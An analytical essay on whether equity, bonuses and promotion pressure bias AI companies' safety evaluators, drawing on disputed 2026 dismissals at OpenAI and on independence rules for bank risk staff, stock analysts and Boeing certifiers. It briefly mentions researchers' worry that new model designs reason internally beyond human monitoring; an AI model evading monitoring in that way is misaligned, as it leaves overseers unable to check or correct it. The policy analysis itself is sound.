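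OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that the company was in fact pausing training when the essay appeared. OpenAI also said that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the core of Robinson's criticism was correct and that practices good enough for the models of 2025 were no longer sufficient. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success.

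Robinson attributes the trouble to culture. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as tracing it to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Engadget's summary of the essay does not mention bonuses, ratings or promotion. Pay could still contribute, because a company that values speed will probably promote fast people, who then set the next deadlines. But if the leaders simply believe they can fix whatever goes wrong, paying risk evaluators differently would do little to change that belief or the launch schedule.

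### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, two days before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

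The fullest account is the Journal's later article, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer the three had raised concerns about new model designs that do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out in a form people can read and monitor. Balesni had worked on a proposal that companies agree not to build such models. He says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while a vice president wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property.

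On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

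They say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none of them in writing. Korbak says the reason was how he communicated with METR, although, in his words, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for recruiting and later asked IT to remove it, but they never did. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. She also said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

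Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual" in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes he lost his job because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI denies this in a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and refers to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, without saying what the breach was.

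Both accounts could be partly true. A company looking for a leak of its most valuable designs has good reason to worry about messages that delete themselves, and an employee can break a rule and also be an inconvenient critic. It would help to know how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules without criticising the company. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, other OpenAI employees presumably use them and have kept their jobs.

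In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Leike's team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was a security warning he took to the board. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in the newsletter thezvi, finds his claim credible and notes one difference: he says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for.

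The 2026 dispute is about sharing information, not a launch date, and neither the Journal's article nor KJZZ's mentions the researchers' bonuses, ratings or promotion prospects. But the dispute is relevant to the cost of objecting. In the invented example, a 1% risk of dismissal added $10,000 to that cost for the employee. If news like this led her to put the risk at 5%, it would add $50,000, more than the $40,000 she expected to lose through a lower chance of promotion. Her estimate depends on what she believes happened to her colleagues. OpenAI may have had excellent reasons, but she can't take them into account if it keeps them private. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns, though nobody has measured how many feel this way.

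The researchers' letter, published on 8 October, asked OpenAI to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in thezvi, reports that all three researchers say the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Assessors cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell the assessors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

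One of the four, Transluce, may be able to examine launch pressure more closely. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, for which Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions. That could show whether findings are given less weight as they pass to more senior staff, though probably not whether pay is the reason.

By the time the Journal published its longer article, Balesni sounded less certain of the motive. He wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

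### Promotion for launches at Google

The most direct testimony that careers depend on launches comes from outside AI safety. Michael Lynch, a software engineer who left Google in 2018, wrote in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* that he had taken over a neglected data system, fixed its bugs and added tests. A promotion committee that had never met him turned him down because it couldn't see what effect his work had had. After that, he avoided any task that wouldn't help his case for promotion. Noam Bardin, who ran the navigation company Waze under Google's ownership, wrote after leaving in 2021 that promotion did more for an employee's wealth than the product's growth did, so people chose projects by their chances of promotion.

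Lynch's rejected work resembles safety testing because nothing breaks when either goes well. An evaluator facing a similar panel would probably have the same trouble.

But Lynch and Bardin were describing product work at one company, and Google has since changed its review system. Safety staff also produce things that a panel can look up, such as research papers, new tests and safety reports. These may count for a lot at a company that takes safety seriously, and an evaluator who finds a serious flaw might be promoted for it. Companies usually publish a model's safety report at launch, though, so an employee judged by her published reports still does better when the model comes out.

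### What is documented, alleged and inferred

A claim below counts as documented if the company has confirmed it or nobody seriously disputes it, alleged if people with direct knowledge make it and others contest it, and inferred if it rests on reasoning from other facts.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o launch put safety staff under strain | Documented | OpenAI acknowledged the stress but denied cutting corners |
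| OpenAI and Anthropic paused training over safety problems in 2026 | Documented | Both companies announced pauses |
| Internal safety tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Documented | Press reports, consistent with OpenAI's statement that it holds back models |
| Shorter tests made OpenAI's safety checks less thorough | Alleged | Testers said so, while OpenAI credits automation |
| OpenAI's launch schedule leaves too little room for care | Alleged | Robinson says so, and OpenAI disagrees |
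| OpenAI dismissed three researchers because of their safety work | Alleged | The researchers say so, and OpenAI denies it |
| The three researchers mishandled sensitive information | Alleged | OpenAI says so without details, and they deny leaking |
| Promotion criteria at AI companies penalise safety objections | Inferred | Accounts of product work at Google |
| Pay has led safety staff to soften findings or stop looking | Inferred | Economic theory and the size of equity holdings |

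Even the well-supported claims come from an unrepresentative group of people. Someone who resigns in protest has a reason to write an essay, and newspapers have a reason to report it, while a colleague who thinks the tests are adequate usually carries on working. If three of a company's 100 safety staff resign and speak out, the public hears the same three worrying accounts whether 10 of the 100 felt pressed to approve launches or 60 did. The number of public complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how common the pressure is.

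Silence is hard to interpret as well. Some staff who stay silent are content, but others may fear losing their jobs or shares. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The Financial Times partly avoided this problem by granting its sources anonymity, though they had also chosen to talk.

A July 2026 petition included more people who stayed in their jobs. It asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and Wang counted 1,386 signatures, which she guessed was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading companies. People give up much less by signing a petition than by resigning, so the signatories are probably more typical of staff than people who publish resignation essays. But the petition was about the speed of the whole industry, and someone could sign it while thinking her own team's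 tests are fine. Nobody knows how many of the employees who didn't sign disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw it.

The record of stopped releases has a similar bias. When news of a cancelled launch leaks, the company has to explain it and may get some credit, but nothing records that a launch went ahead because somebody toned down a paragraph.

Accounts from people who resign have another weakness as evidence about pay. Employees who resign give up their unvested equity, so those who leave in protest tend to be the ones money influences least. An evaluator who changed "should not ship" to "needs further testing" because her shares were about to vest is unlikely to resign over it or tell a reporter, and she may not have noticed that the shares affected her choice.

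## How banks, stock analysts and aircraft makers separate the pay of people who check

Companies in other industries also employ people to check work that their colleagues want to sell. Banks employ risk managers who can object to a trader's deal, brokers employ analysts who rate the shares their colleagues help to issue, and Boeing employs the engineers who certify its aircraft on behalf of the US regulator. In each case, a public failure led the authorities to write or tighten rules on these employees' independence, but the rules differ greatly in how much they cover pay. Researchers know most about the analysts, because they publish thousands of ratings that anyone can compare with later share prices.

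### Risk managers at banks

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks paid large bonuses out of short-term profits on loans and securities that could lose money years later. In its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, named these bonuses as one of many causes of the crisis. In several surveys, over 80% of market participants agreed that pay had contributed. Bonuses were also slow to fall afterwards, and even in years when a bank lost money overall, most of its employees usually still received a good part of what they had earned in the boom.

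The third principle covers staff in control functions, such as risk management and compliance, who check the units that earn revenue. Under this principle, banks should pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and front-line employees should not influence the amount. The Forum also warned against paying them too little, because a badly paid risk department may attract weaker staff and have less authority in arguments with traders.

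The Forum became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that same month. In September 2009 it published more detailed standards, asking the directors who set pay to work closely with those who oversee risk. The EU turned the third principle into law in Article 92 of its 2013 Capital Requirements Directive. Banks must pay control staff for "the achievement of the objectives linked to their functions", whatever the results of the business they control. The compensation committee (called the remuneration committee in European rules) directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. Its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also requires in the *Control Functions* part of its rulebook that the pay be high enough to attract qualified and experienced people.

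Under these rules, a risk manager who reviews loans to property developers can earn a bonus for thorough reviews and for spotting weak loans, but not for the property team's financial results. She may still own shares in the bank, so the rules don't completely remove her interest in its profits.

Regulators treat the people who take the risks differently, by making them wait for part of their bonus. The Forum compared a trader who closes his positions every evening with a colleague who earns fees by arranging long-term loans. Both may bring in the same profit this year, but the bank will not know for years whether the loans were good. Article 94 of the EU directive therefore requires banks to defer at least 40% of the bonus of an employee whose decisions affect the bank's risk, for at least four years, and 60% for particularly large bonuses. Someone with a €200,000 bonus must wait for at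 least €80,000 of it. If the bank pays the €80,000 in four yearly instalments and the loans go bad after the second, it can cancel the remaining €40,000 (malus) and try to recover what it has already paid (clawback).

The UK's rules were at first stricter than the EU's. Its most senior bankers had to wait at least seven years for the last of their deferred pay and received none of it before the third year. To make the UK more competitive, regulators abolished the bonus cap inherited from the EU in October 2023, then in October 2025 cut the deferral period to four years and allowed payments from the first year. These changes apply to risk-takers' pay and do not alter the principle that control staff's pay should not depend on the results of the people they check.

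The Forum had expected this kind of pressure. It thought voluntary reform was unlikely to last because a bank that acted alone would lose staff to its competitors. The British retreat suggests that countries that act alone face a milder form of the same problem.

Did independent risk managers make banks safer? Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study that the Journal of Finance published the following year, tried to find out by scoring roughly seventy large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. Their index combines several features:

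- whether the bank has a chief risk officer, and whether that person is an executive and among the five best paid
- how the risk officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- how experienced and how active the board's risk committee is

From 1995 to 2010, banks that scored higher on this index had lower tail risk in the following year, meaning that their shares fell less on that year's worst 5% of trading days. They also had a higher return on their assets. Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it.

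The index mixes pay with four or five other things that tend to go together, so this result is not clear evidence for paying risk officers well. An earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), controlled for fixed differences between banks and for factors such as size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. Those controls don't rule out a change in the board's attitude to risk. A board that becomes more cautious may hire a stronger risk officer at higher pay and tell traders to take less risk at about the same time, and the higher pay need not have caused the drop in risk.

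The index also measures how much the risk officer earns, but not what the pay is based on. A bank that gave him an enormous bonus tied to trading profits would score higher, even though Article 92 forbids that arrangement. The study is therefore decent evidence that banks whose risk departments have high standing tend to be safer, but it provides very little on the effect of separating those departments' pay from the business.

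*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) offers a cleaner test because it uses the US Dodd-Frank Act, which forced some banks to change and left others alone. The Act required bank holding companies with over $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with over $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. But even this design cannot isolate the effect of how the officer is paid, because the thresholds change only whether the committee and the officer exist.

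### Analysts who rate their employer's clients

In the late 1990s, large US brokerage firms employed both investment bankers, who earned fees by helping companies sell shares, and analysts, who told investors which shares to buy. A company choosing a bank would prefer one whose analyst liked the company. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, investigators alleged that bankers evaluated analysts' performance and that analysts' pay depended partly on how much they contributed to banking revenue. At one point around 2000, analysts issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell".

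Ten firms settled with federal and state authorities in 2003 for more than $1.4 billion, and two more settled in 2004. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges (Gude 2012, *Research Analyst Regulation*).

*Addendum A*, a list of undertakings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, barred bankers from having any say in analysts' pay or evaluations, and barred firms from basing that pay directly or indirectly on investment banking revenue. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to reflect measurable quality and accuracy, for example how the analyst's ratings and forecasts compared with those of other firms. Each firm had to write down its criteria in advance and record the basis for its decisions on lead analysts' pay, and its compensation committee had to review the process every year. Pay could still depend on the results of the firm as a whole, including what its bankers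 earned.

The whole industry is now subject to *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body. It bans firms from basing an analyst's pay on specific banking deals or on the analyst's contributions to banking. A committee with no members from investment banking must approve each lead analyst's pay every year, and must consider, among other things, how well the analyst's recommendations matched the shares' later performance. Nobody at the firm may retaliate against an analyst whose unfavourable report might hurt business. The rule is looser than the settlement in one respect, since an analyst's pay may apparently still reflect the firm's total banking revenue if the research report discloses it.

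For more than a decade the settling firms had to follow both sets of terms. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining undertakings (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former head of the SEC, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, replied in *Time to Move On* that the industry rule serves the same purpose and covers over 250 more firms. He also noted that analysts broke the ban on soliciting business over a share offering planned in 2014, both at firms covered by the settlement and at one that wasn't.

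#### Less optimistic, and less informative

GAO reviewed ten studies of analysts' recommendations after the reforms. Six looked at whether analysts became less optimistic, and five of those found that they did. The ratio of buy to sell recommendations, which had peaked at 35 to 1, was down to about 3 to 1 by June 2003.

Most of that drop may have had little to do with the rules. It began in mid-2000, as internet shares were collapsing, and the first of the new rules came in May 2002. Analysts with no conflict of interest would also have recommended fewer shares in those years. Stronger evidence that the rules mattered is that, after the first one took effect, analysts at the firms that later settled cut their buy recommendations more sharply than analysts elsewhere, who faced the same falling market.

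*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts whose firm had recently helped a company sell its securities with analysts who had no such connection. Before the reforms, the connected analysts were more likely to rate the company a buy. Afterwards this difference largely disappeared, but the connected analysts were still less willing than the others to issue a negative rating. That remaining reluctance is a concern for AI companies, because a risk evaluator's job is to report bad news.

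Analysts can become less biased without getting better at telling good shares from bad ones. The same study found that recommendations as a whole became less informative. Buy ratings became more informative because analysts gave fewer of them, but neutral and negative ratings became common and less informative. Other studies in GAO's review had conflicting results on whether the reforms made recommendations more informative or more profitable to follow.

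Two of the studies compared analysts' ratings of shares with their own earnings forecasts. A company's forecast earnings can be used to estimate what its shares should be worth, and an honest analyst should give better ratings to shares that look cheap on that estimate. In one study, analysts tended to favour shares that looked expensive before the reforms and shares that looked cheap afterwards. In the other, analysts already tended to favour shares that looked cheap, and this tendency became significantly stronger. This is good evidence about independence because it tests whether analysts' ratings follow from their forecasts, even if the forecasts are wrong.

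*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed the settlement, but found strong evidence that it continued at other banks. Industry-wide rules banned deal-based pay at those other banks as well. The settling banks had also paid large penalties and accepted stricter terms, with independent monitors checking whether they complied. Some mixture of these probably mattered more than the ban alone, and nobody has separated the effect of pay from the rest.

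The reforms also had drawbacks, and their benefits were uneven. A 2016 doctoral thesis, *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact*, concludes that the limits on pay caused many of the most highly ranked analysts to leave this part of the industry. Mark Uyeda, a member of the commission that agreed to end the settlement, called its requirements outdated and costly in a statement printed in Markets Media's *SEC Amends Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). He expected more research to become available without them. Fewer analysts now cover smaller companies, though Cook attributes this to various causes. A study described in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* found that, twenty years on, recommendations had improved for professional investors but not for ordinary ones.

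### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers for much of the checking of a new airliner. It authorises a large manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees. These unit members, whom Boeing pays at its own unit, check designs and finished aircraft against the regulations and approve them on the FAA's behalf. They are closer to risk evaluators than bank staff or analysts are, because any one of them can hold up the company's main product by refusing approval.

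Section 183.57 of the FAA's rules requires the manufacturer to give members of these units enough authority to do the job and to protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. It contains nothing specific about pay.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House of Representatives' transport committee investigated, and its 2020 report included results from Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes. Investigators mainly blamed the software's design and Boeing's failure to tell the regulator and pilots enough about it.

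Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed at the end of 2020, the FAA has to approve each new unit member, and a supervisor who interferes with one can face a civil penalty. The Act's examples of interference are harassment, berating, threats and conflicting duties. They don't include a poor pay rise, and a unit member would find it much harder to prove that a poor pay rise was interference than to prove that a supervisor had berated them.

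The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and holding over 250 interviews. By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which determine who is sent home first when work runs short. In its view, this affected unit members' ability to do their work. The panel did not count how often managers had retaliated in these ways.

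The furlough ranking is the more interesting of the two because rules about bonuses would not affect it, and a refusal to sign may count against somebody in a layoff years later. The AI evaluator in the invented case has a similar problem, since no bonus formula would remove her risk of dismissal.

Pressure on unit members evidently continued after the new law. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a unit member had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. One alleged case cannot show whether such pressure has become rarer since 2020. No study comparable to those on stock analysts has measured whether unit members' decisions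 improved.

### What AI developers can copy

The differences between these jobs decide which of the rules would work at an AI company.

| | Bank risk staff | Stock analysts | Boeing unit members | AI risk evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon an error shows | Months to many years | Days to about a year | At a later inspection, or after years in service | Hours or days for common misuse, possibly never for rare harm |
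| How often errors show | Bad loans every year, crises rarely | Constantly, through share prices | Defects fairly often, fatal crashes very rarely | Small failures often, catastrophes not so far |
| Who enforces independence | Bank supervisors | Securities regulators | The FAA | Mostly the company itself |

The settlement's requirement to reward accuracy suits analysts, whose work can be checked often. An analyst may cover fifteen companies that each report results every quarter, which allows sixty checks a year. Suppose instead that a risk evaluator works on five releases a year, and that each release she approves has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident if she is careful and 4% if she is careless. After five years, or 25 releases, a careful evaluator has a 60% chance of a clean record and a careless one still has a 36% chance. A bonus for having no incidents would often reward careless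 evaluators, and an evaluator may change jobs before the five years are up.

Nobody finds out if a safety reviewer was wrong to stop a release, whereas a share that an analyst wrongly rated "sell" keeps trading, so people can see the mistake in its price. An unreleased model harms no one, so a bonus for avoiding incidents would also reward the reviewer for objecting to every release. The Financial Stability Forum advised banks on work that is similarly hard to assess. It said that a firm that cannot assess an employee's performance in a business probably can't fully assess the risks of that business either, and may want to do less of it.

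Comparing conclusions with the evidence behind them is more promising, because it doesn't depend on waiting for a disaster. Reviewers could take an evaluator's test results from several models and check whether similar results led to similar wording. If she wrote "should not ship" about a few dangerous answers in a small sample when no launch was near, but "needs further testing" about similar results a week before a launch, reviewers would have reason to ask her why. There would be far fewer reports than share ratings to compare, so the comparison could raise questions about individual cases but would rarely settle whether pay was to blame. Stock ratings also became less informative, which is a reason to check for the opposite fault. A safety team that attaches a grave warning to every model is more cautious, but its warnings don't help anyone decide which model to hold back.

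An AI company could directly copy the rule that people responsible for a launch have no say in evaluators' pay, ratings or layoffs, since the rule does not depend on how quickly errors show. It would also cost little. The Forum's worry about competition applied to banks that cut traders' bonuses, whereas an AI developer can change who signs an evaluator's review without cutting her pay. Losing staff becomes a real danger only if the new arrangement lowers their total pay, as seems to have happened with the star analysts.

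Such a rule would be weaker at an AI company than in the older industries for two reasons. First, a unit member at Boeing checks an aircraft against detailed published regulations and can point to the one it breaches, while an AI evaluator usually has to argue about whether safeguards are sufficient, and her seniors can disagree with her, sincerely or not. Second, enforcement would be weaker. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, mentions suitable incentives and independence for staff who assess the most serious risks, but it sets no detailed pay rules like those for analysts. A company that polices itself can drop its own rule when a launch matters most. Bias persisted at the banks outside the settlement, which suggests that even an industry-wide rule may do little when firms don't expect to be penalized for breaking it.

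The exception for firm-wide results is the part that transfers worst to AI companies. It does limited damage at a bank with many businesses, but a company like OpenAI or Anthropic sells little besides its models, so an evaluator who holds shares is paid according to the results of what she checks. Read literally, Article 92 would be hard to reconcile with paying her in shares at all.

In the invented example, objecting cost the evaluator $58,000, before counting the risk of an incident. Rules like those for analysts could remove at most $49,000 of that cost, by abolishing the launch bonus and keeping the launch managers out of decisions about her promotion. For the more serious finding, which would cut the share price by 20%, the rules would still remove only $49,000, and she would still lose $180,000 on her shares.

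## Choosing between cash, shares and deferred pay

Rules about who reviews the evaluator cannot touch that $180,000, because she loses it on her shares. Adam Scholl's proposal in 2024 was to stop paying risk evaluators in shares at all. His case takes only a few sentences, and it has four steps:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
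2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. So roughly everyone whose job is to raise the alarm risks losing a huge sum by raising it.
4. Companies could avoid this conflict simply by paying risk evaluators in cash.

The first step has decent support because one participant in the discussion under the post cited job listings from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that safety staff receive equity. The second is plausible for a company that sells little besides models, but less so for Google. The third holds mainly for findings that would stop releases altogether, as the invented figures showed.

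Scholl also assumes that the money would affect what evaluators conclude. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a 2025 post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gave a reason to think so, arguing that it will seldom be obvious that a particular decision puts human survival at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear. The biology result in the invented case is unclear in this way.

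Suppose the company replaces all the evaluator's shares with cash of the same value. Before counting the risk of an incident, objecting would cost her $49,000 for either finding, instead of $58,000 for the routine one and $229,000 for the serious one. But once the 2% risk of an incident is included, the routine objection already cost her only $49,000 when she held shares, because they gave her as much reason to fear an incident as to fear a delay. Cash removes both reasons, so it makes no difference to the three-week retest. If an incident were more likely than 2%, she would have less financial reason to object with cash than with shares. The proposal is most useful for findings that would sharply lower the share price.

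Changing her future pay wouldn't achieve even that by itself, because she would still own $3 million in shares she had already earned. The company would also have to buy those shares or let her sell them.

### Whether a shareholder's warning carries more weight

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Scholl with the best objection he knew, without fully endorsing it. If an evaluator owns as much equity as her colleagues, a warning that could lower the value of the shares could also cost her money, so they have reason to believe she means it. Greenblatt also thought it helps if evaluators are ordinary employees, because colleagues then feel some loyalty to them and the evaluators are less likely to feel that they belong to a rival AI safety camp. The company may then be more willing to respect an expensive decision from them.

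Scholl thought this was backwards. In his view, an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then act on the estimate, preferably in a way it has decided in advance. He took it as evidence of broken risk management if the company's response depended on how loyal she seemed or how much she lost by giving the warning.

Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect AI companies to have risk management that works so well. He added that even a well-run company would find it tricky to decide in advance what it would do. For instance, OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard is loose enough that who is asking could influence the decision.

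Greenblatt considers it a key question whether evaluators fail to raise the alarm or companies fail to listen to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators paid in cash object to nine out of ten dangerous releases and management acts on 30% of their objections. Their objections then stop 27% of dangerous releases. If owning shares makes evaluators object to only six out of ten, management would have to trust them enough to act on 45% of their objections to stop as many.

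That is a lot to ask, particularly since colleagues don't normally know how many shares an evaluator has. Even with no shares, she would risk money by giving a warning. In the routine example, the lower chance of promotion costs her $40,000, more than four times her expected loss on the shares.

Another commenter under Carlsmith's post thought the objection might hold inside a company but not outside it. An employee can tell colleagues that a pause would hurt her shares as well as theirs. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and many believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The commenter thought it better to have no visible conflict of interest when speaking to them.

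Greenblatt himself still came down on the side of cash.

### What cash pay would cost

Scholl's readers also wondered whether AI companies could afford to pay staff entirely in cash. One estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand of them would take roughly another $600 million a year. But another reader pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and for a team of fifty the extra cash would be about $30 million a year.

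The pay estimate dates from 2024 and may be too high for Anthropic. In November 2025, a commenter under Carlsmith's post said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. If two-thirds of that was equity, replacing the equity would cost about $367,000 a person, or $18 million for fifty people. Neither figure is official, and pay may have risen since.

Either sum is small for a company this size. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, and its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion averaged about $30 million every four hours. A listed company can also raise the cash by selling investors the shares it would otherwise have given the evaluators.

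The cost to employees is harder to deal with. Anthropic's stock units from June 2025 had risen more than fifteenfold in value by the November 2026 offering, so an evaluator who received $367,000 in them would have had about $5.6 million, compared with $367,000 for a colleague paid in cash. Cash was a fair swap for the stock on the day of the award, when nobody knew what would happen to the price, but it would be hard to persuade the colleague of that now. Companies may have to offer a premium to get good people to accept cash, and a 50% premium would raise the $18 million to about $27 million.

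Other people might gladly accept cash, because shares can also fall. Anthropic shares worth $3 million at the opening price on their first day of trading had lost nearly $400,000 in value by the close. A 1% fall caused by a delayed launch would be easy to miss among price changes of that size.

The company also has to decide who counts as a risk evaluator. A participant in the 2024 discussion thought it should define the role anyway, but warned that separate pay would make it harder for people to move in and out of it. An engineer who joins the evaluation team may still hold shares from her old job, and an evaluator who hopes to join a product team next year may already care about the share price because she would receive shares there.

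Staff paid in cash can still buy shares or be married to someone who owns them. In a 2024 exchange under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, who was moving into AI policy work and is married to Anthropic's president, whether he was trying to reduce his financial stake. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no current plan to sell all her equity. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial about her company whether or not she kept them.

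His point about votes also applies to evaluators. An evaluator at Anthropic who was paid only in cash would have no shares to pledge to charity, so she would have almost none of the special votes that come with pledging them, even though she knows more than most about the risks.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would harm the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, or see its shares lose value, but accepted that some risk of distortion would remain.

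Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. It might bias his judgement without his noticing, or he might see clearly what was best for the world and still want something else as a shareholder. Refusing the equity would greatly reduce the conflict, and other people could see that he had refused it. But an employee on a cash salary can also keep quiet for fear of losing it.

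He weighed this against what he could do with the money. He could give it away, and he thought that people who share his approach to charity should probably be glad that various Anthropic employees had not turned their equity down. It could also give him security and the freedom to choose later jobs, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps cover the cost of raising children. His best guess was that he should accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He noted that he would have a conflict of interest even before any of it vested, because he would be expecting it.

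This account candidly explains why someone who takes the conflict seriously might still accept the shares. It also suggests that companies shouldn't leave the choice to individuals, because the people who refuse them may be those least influenced by money.

Carlsmith was unsure what the general policy should be. A company could give equity to nobody, or it could give only safety staff cash instead of equity and keep their total pay level with everyone else's. It could also pay safety staff substantially less, but he thought this would put off strong researchers who care about both safety and money. If colleagues instead expected safety staff to turn down equity, that would amount to a large pay cut.

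Paying everyone in cash would cover the manager, the committee and the chief executive who handle a safety finding, and the company wouldn't need to decide who counts as an evaluator. But at $367,000 a person, it would cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion a year for its 5,300 employees, and it would remove the prospect of sudden wealth that helps the company compete for engineers. Paying only safety staff in cash would be cheap, but the people who can overrule them would keep their shares.

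A company could draw the line between the two and include everyone who writes, reviews or approves a safety finding. Anthropic already has five overseers without a stake at the top, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whom International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (2026) describes as "financially disinterested". They elect directors but do not rule on individual models.

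### Selling on a fixed schedule

A company that wants to keep giving evaluators shares can have them sell on dates fixed in advance. If the evaluator sells her $3 million of shares in eight equal quarterly portions, she has $1.5 million left after a year, assuming a steady price and no new awards. Her expected loss on the shares halves to $4,500, and the cost of objecting falls from $58,000 to $53,500. After two years the cost is $49,000, the same as with cash.

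The trading plans that Anthropic requires of most of its staff already work much like this. Mint reports that a wealth manager who advises some of these employees thinks the plans will let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more easily. An evaluator might also be able to show an alarming result to more colleagues without giving them a chance to sell their shares first.

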